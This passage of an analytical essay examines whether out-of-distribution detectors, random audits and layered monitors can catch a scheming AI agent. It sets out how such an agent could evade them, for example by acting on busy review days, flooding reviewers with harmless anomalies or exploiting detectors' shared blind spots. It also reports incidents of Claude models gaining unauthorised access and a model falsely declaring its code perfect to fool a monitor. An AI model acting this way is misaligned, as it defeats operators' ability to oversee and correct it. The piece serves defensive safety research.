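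In one construction, the classifier reverses its answer when the fine details of an input contain a valid digital signature, which only someone with the company's secret key can produce. Nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, although someone who read its code might notice the signature check. These backdoors can also survive further training by the bank.

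Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. It applies to a type of model that starts from randomly chosen features. The company follows the prescribed training procedure exactly but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. If certain lattice problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient test can distinguish these numbers from numbers drawn from the prescribed distribution.

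Goldwasser and colleagues also examine whether smoothing with random noise could neutralise a backdoor that no one has detected. Smoothing works only if there is a limit on how much the trigger changes an input. A company that knew what noise the bank would add could design a trigger that still works despite that noise.

The defender's task in the backdoor game is easier than the bank's, because the defender receives the trigger along with the function. Christiano and colleagues study this game because operators who monitor an agent while it runs are in the same position. Their result on circuits shows that having the trigger is still not always enough.

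### When the agent picks the moment

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy between a backdoor and a scheming agent does not extend to the random trigger. In the game, the attacker needs a strategy that works for whichever trigger is randomly chosen. A scheming agent can instead betray its operators whenever it judges that it would succeed, and that judgement may depend on circumstances that never arose in training, such as access to a new server.

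The defence by learning relies on the random draw. The theorem guarantees reliable predictions only for inputs from the same distribution as the random sample. Even within that distribution, the 0.15% in the example is an average over triggers, so an agent that knew which inputs the defender would get wrong could wait for one of those.

A defence can exist even when the attacker chooses the inputs freely. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) proves that one exists for every task with a bounded VC dimension, in a game where the attacker chooses the inputs but can't choose the distribution. Its definitions differ too much from those of the backdoor game for the results to apply there directly.

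Learning also has a more basic weakness as a defence against scheming. If ordinary training produced a scheming agent, similar training on its behaviour may produce another. The copies might then agree with the original when it betrays its overseers, so the majority vote would not detect the betrayal. Christiano and colleagues therefore expect more from mechanistic defences, which might find the part of the model that recognises whether it is still in training. They have few examples of such defences, and the one for decision trees assumes random inputs.

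In other respects, the game gives the attacker too much power. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographically scrambled backdoor, although Christiano and colleagues think it could easily produce a model that is hard to read in a looser sense. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that an attacker introduces through training data from the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues constructed. In its setting, the initial weights and the random numbers used in training do not depend on the trigger, so the attacker can't hide a secret pattern in them. A model that learns to scheme in ordinary training is probably closer to this case, since nobody chose its random numbers to conceal anything.

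Operators may also have the full training history, which the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original key could recognise the trigger immediately. ARC plans to monitor training and record new structure in the weights as it forms, because a finished model might be impossible to decipher. The researcher who describes the plan says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of such structure.

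## What this means for protocols that assume the agent may be hostile

The fourth premise in the case for OOD detection is that flags come early enough, and are few enough, to act on. A control protocol depends on this because a flag has no effect until a person or program responds to it. The premise can fail even if the agent never tries to evade the detector, because harmful acts are rare and people can investigate only a limited number of alarms.

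### Base rates and the review budget

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A detector that catches 95% of harmful actions at a false positive rate of 1% will catch nine or ten of them. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless actions, so only about one in a thousand flagged actions is harmful.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did a similar calculation for a small computer network that logs 1,000,000 records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. The anomaly detectors with published results at the time had rates at least ten times that. Axelsson also cites research on operators of power stations and paper mills, which suggests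 that most of them stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Now suppose the company can investigate 200 cases a day. At an hour per case, that is full-time work for 25 people. To keep cases within this limit, the operators need a false positive rate of at most about 0.02%, a fiftieth of the original rate. They can achieve this by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more harmful actions. The next table shows how many it would still catch if the scores of normal and harmful actions followed bell curves of equal width.

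| AUROC of the detector | Harmful actions caught at a 1% false positive rate | Harmful actions caught at 0.02% |
|---|---|---|
| 99.75% | 95% | 67% |
| 99% | 83% | 40% |
| 95% | 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 30% | 4% |

An AUROC of 95% would be a good result in most of the experiments on agents, yet such a detector would catch only about one of ten harmful actions a day at a false alarm rate of 0.02%. This estimate assumes that scores follow bell curves far into the tail. Real scores may not, so operators have to measure the false alarm rate on a large amount of normal data. At a rate of 0.02%, a test on 10,000 normal actions would produce two false alarms on average, which is too few to set a threshold precisely.

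Operators can tolerate a higher false positive rate if they score whole runs instead of single actions. If the million actions make up 10,000 runs of 100 actions each, 200 reviews a day allow a false positive rate of 2% per run. But a run takes longer to review than an action, and one harmful step among 99 ordinary ones may hardly change the run's score.

A hostile agent can also take advantage of an overworked review team. Axelsson mentions advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms. An agent could likewise act on a busy day, or create one by first producing a few hundred harmless anomalies. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring signals, which makes the detector useless.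 Waiting makes sense if a real intruder is likely to set off more alarms, but it is much riskier with an agent that needs to act only once.

### Random audits

The table assumes that the agent does not disguise its actions. If it imitates normal behaviour perfectly, its harmful actions produce the same distribution of scores as normal ones, so any detector flags them at its false positive rate. If that rate is 0.02% and the agent takes ten harmful actions a day, the detector would flag one about every 500 days.

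The company could do equally well by ignoring the scores and reviewing 200 actions a day at random, since each harmful action would again have a 0.02% chance of review. Axelsson uses the same comparison as a basic check on any detector. Flagging at random always gives equal detection and false positive rates, so a useful detector needs a detection rate higher than its false positive rate.

An out-of-distribution detector can do worse than chance against an agent that knows the detector. In two of Franzmeyer and colleagues' control tasks, the detector flagged one kind of disguised attack less often than normal runs. An agent can't lower its chance of a random audit this way if it can neither predict nor influence which runs are selected.

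An audit also has to examine something that the detector doesn't. If a harmful payment leaves the same log entry as a legitimate one, an auditor who rereads the log will approve it too. The auditor might have to call the supplier to confirm the account number, which is slow but can expose harm that no detector score could.

The best use of the budget is probably a mixture. If r is the chance that a random audit selects an action and d is the chance that the detector flags it, the chance of a review is

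p = r + (1 − r) · d

If the company uses all 200 reviews on the highest scores, r is zero, and an agent that can avoid high scores has no risk of review. If it uses them all for random audits, even an undisguised theft has only a 0.02% chance of review. With the best detector in the table, moving 50 reviews to random audits lowers the share of undisguised harmful actions it catches from 67% to 64%. The drop is small because the 50 flags given up have the lowest scores of the 200.

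The benefit to the company depends on which actions it audits. If it spreads the 50 audits over a million actions, each action has a 0.005% chance of being audited, which is too low to be of much use. But perhaps only 2,000 actions a day could do serious harm, such as large payments and changes to access rights. If the company audits 50 of those at random, each has a 2.5% chance of being audited. If the agent commits ten harmful acts a day among them, the audits have a 22% chance of selecting at least one on any day and an 83% chance over a week.

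A single harmful act still has a 97.5% chance of escaping detection. An agent that weighs gains against losses would be deterred only if its loss from being caught were more than 39 times its gain from succeeding. The company also has to list the dangerous kinds of action in advance, although part of the appeal of anomaly detection was not needing such a list.

Random audits also let the company estimate how often high-stakes actions are harmful. After 100 days, it has checked 5,000 of them. If none was harmful, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.06% of all high-stakes actions in that period were harmful, or 1.2 a day, as long as the auditors can recognise harm. If the agent may be hiding from the detector, 100 days without a flag would not support any such estimate.

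### Why miss rates do not multiply

Operators might hope to make up for a weak detector by adding others. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, so all ten fail together once in ten billion cases.

Failures are often far from independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial shared failure. Language models that judge text have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine carried about as much information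 as 2.2 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer, so two excellent monitors from one company may work poorly as a pair.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap for systems that check an agent's actions before they run. The test set included 560 actions that such a system should block. Yang converts the joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

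n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Observed joint miss rate | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.3 |
| A set of fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.1 |

The second judge added much less than the rules did, although it was more accurate on its own. In these figures, a referral to a human counts as a success. When Yang counted referrals as misses, five conclusions reversed. The stricter count seems right for a company whose reviewers have no spare time.

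Adding a second detector can also do more harm than good. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors of machine-written text and found that their false alarms were practically independent (both flagged 5,278 human pages, against 5,422 expected by chance), but their misses were correlated. If operators investigate whatever either detector flags, a pair like this produces nearly twice as many false alarms as one detector and catches fewer extra cases than the individual miss rates suggest.

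None of these tests involved an adversary. The multiplication is irrelevant if an agent chooses its actions, because it needs only one harmful action that every detector misses. In Yang's test, the rules and the judge missed the same seven of the 560 actions. An agent that could identify one of those seven and achieve its aim with it would pass both checks every time. Yang therefore warns against treating a high n as protection from an adaptive attacker.

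Experiments on images support the warning. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes an attack on a combination of three detectors, which flagged a picture if any one of the three did. The attackers treated the combination as a single classifier and defeated it. It was not much more secure than its parts, because pictures that fooled one detector often fooled the others.

Several OOD scores computed from the same log are likely to share blind spots. Johnston and colleagues computed OOD scores from language models' activations, and the scores' AUROCs were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers. It would be better to combine checks so that evading one triggers another. For example, an agent can get around a limit on transfer size by splitting a large transfer into forty small ones, but this raises the number of transfers, which another check can flag. Checking a record the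 agent can't alter, such as the bank's statement, helps more than computing another score from the agent's account of what it did.

### Training on flags

When a detector flags bad behaviour, developers may want to train the agent not to repeat it. The crudest way is to penalise the agent for a high OOD score. This penalty supplies the gradient that an agent lacks at run time, so the policy would optimise against the detector, as Pan and colleagues warned.

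*When should we train against a scheming monitor* divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers that the monitor detects, and strong schemers that evade it. Suppose their probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%. If training against the monitor eliminates the weak schemers and changes nothing else, the chance of an aligned model rises from 30% to 75%, but the chance of a strong schemer also rises, from 10% to 25%.

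Training may do better than that if its lessons generalise. Let R be the factor by which it multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The chance of a strong schemer stays the same or falls only if

R ≥ 1 + P(weak schemer) / P(aligned)

In the example, R has to be at least 3. The more often the monitor detects scheming across different versions of a model, the higher R has to be. Developers could try to estimate R by training against some monitors and testing with others, but the estimate might not hold in situations they did not test.

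Monitors kept out of training may deteriorate as well. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports experiments at Aether Research in which a language model could cheat on coding tasks but was penalised if one monitor found its answer suspicious. In one run, the model learned to state hundreds of times that its code was perfect. The AUROC of a stronger monitor that was not used in training fell from 0.996 to 0.810, partly because honest answers now contained the same suspicious claims. Training against strong monitors usually had no such effect, and often made the other monitors better at recognising cheating. The experiments used one model and one set of tasks, so developers should test their own held-out monitors during training.

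The counter-argument is that ignoring a flagged case also has a drawback, and that developers can learn from the case without rewarding low detector scores. ARC's plan is to shut down a flagged model and retrain it on the case. A slow but trusted review can decide what the agent should have done, so the training signal comes from the review rather than the detector. If the model learns quickly, a few such corrections might stop it from attempting betrayals before it learns to hide them.

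This is most convincing for frequent, minor misbehaviour, such as deliberately poor work. One commenter on the post about scheming monitors recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible, because training against a monitor ruins it as a measuring instrument and companies have an incentive to declare success once it stops raising alarms. A reply argues that there is little use in watching the same minor failures continue. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours being more open to training on such signals, while accepting that this partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. Anthropic describes an example of this trade-off, in which penalising models according to their answers about their own motives was effective against pretended alignment but could teach them to lie.

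If an agent may be hostile, it is safer to keep OOD scores out of the reward, retrain only on reviewed cases, and keep some detectors out of training entirely. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends holding back some signals in this way. Retraining alone is not enough after a flagged attempt at serious harm, because the attempt is evidence about every copy of the model, and retraining could remove the visible behaviour but leave the motive in place.

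### Monitoring in 2026

Commercial products have begun to combine OOD scores with other checks. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses agents' logs in three layers. Statistical models and small machine-learning models look for outliers, a reasoning model examines the flagged sessions, and a further analysis examines individual tool calls. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in September that the service was in private preview. The article gives the example of an inventory agent that retrieves a whole catalogue, 100 items at a time, at a user's request, which is unusual but breaks no explicit rule.

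Only the outlier layer is an OOD detector in the strict sense. The reasoning layer looks for types of threat Google has defined, such as misuse of tools and abuse of privileges. Google also has separate detectors for known malicious acts. These work alongside the anomaly service, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists one that reports any command searching for passwords or private keys.

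Layers like these can reduce the number of actions people have to review. Applied to the company's million actions, an outlier detector with a 1% false positive rate would pass about 10,000 to the language model. If the model cleared 98% of the harmless ones and flagged 90% of the harmful ones, people would get about 200 false alarms a day, along with eight or nine of the ten harmful actions. But the language model only checks actions that the outlier detector flags. An agent that imitated normal behaviour perfectly would get 99% of its harmful actions past the detector, and the model would have to identify the rest from records that look normal.

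Many companies have not established what normal agent behaviour looks like. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November survey by Abnormal AI, a security vendor with an interest in the subject. Nearly half of the security professionals said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective. Roughly half had baselines for agents, compared with 76% for user sign-ins. One security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine, and said a team might see the network traffic without knowing which agent had caused it. Without a reliable baseline, a company can't know its detector's false positive rate.

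Anthropic took a different approach after its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access and attempts to probe or escape a test environment. The classifier blocks a flagged tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Previously, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished. For training, it built a modified version of the classifier meant to avoid giving the model a reason to evade it.

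This classifier looks for behaviour that people have specified, so it is not an OOD detector. It may miss a danger nobody thought of, but it can act before the harm occurs. Blocking actions based on an OOD score would be harder to tolerate, because at a false positive rate of 1%, an agent would be wrongly stopped about ten times in a task of 1,000 actions.

The same post describes an overloaded review process. Automated monitors checked the environments in which Anthropic trains its models, and people reviewed each flag. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could fix them. Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

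Google's service analyses logs separately from the running agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but its findings may come too late to prevent an act. How much a late flag helps depends on the harm and on who responds. Suppose an agent copies a database in 40 equal transfers, one a minute, and the detector flags the tenth. Pausing the agent automatically at that point would prevent three-quarters of the data from being copied, but if a person first reads the flag half an hour later, the agent will have copied everything.

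If a detector flags an act only after it has happened, the operators can still cancel stolen passwords, restore deleted files, search for earlier acts of the same kind and withdraw the model. They can't recall a message or undo what someone has already done with a secret. A protocol can hold irreversible actions in a queue until the analysis is complete, but this delays them. The prospect of a late flag may also deter an agent that expects to lose its position as a result, but not one that expects its act to put it beyond its operators' reach.

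### What a safety argument may claim

Developers in aviation and other safety-critical industries have to make a safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as putting the burden of proof on developers to show that a product stays within set limits of risk. An OOD detector can contribute to such a case, but what the absence of an alarm shows depends on the danger being considered.

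Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of being careless, a 1% chance of being hostile and perfectly disguised, and a 97% chance of being sound before deployment. Over a month, the detector would flag a careless agent with probability 95%, and a hostile or sound one with probability 5%. After a month without a flag, the chance that the agent is careless falls from 2% to about 0.1%, while the chance that it is hostile rises from 1% to 1.02%.

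| Danger | What the argument may claim | Evidence it needs | What it may not claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, such as faults and unfamiliar conditions | The detector catches a stated share of the tested kinds of fault, with a stated delay and number of false alarms | Tests on realistic faults and new tasks, with precision calculated for the rate at which faults occur in practice | That every unflagged condition is safe, or that the detector will catch untested faults equally often |
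| Careless misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task without hiding it | The detector brings such behaviour to reviewers sooner than random reading would | Tests on real incidents, a reference set that people have checked for the same misbehaviour, and new tests after any training that might affect the scores | That it will catch a rare harmful act that looks ordinary, or that fewer flags after training prove better behaviour |
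| Deliberate concealment by a hostile agent | Random audits give each covered act a known chance of review; for particular harms, the detector may also force the agent to accept delay or do less damage | Audits that the agent cannot predict and that can recognise the harm; attacks by capable testers who know the detector and may choose any action that achieves the harm | The detection rate for undisguised behaviour, the product of several miss rates, or the absence of flags as evidence that the agent is not scheming |
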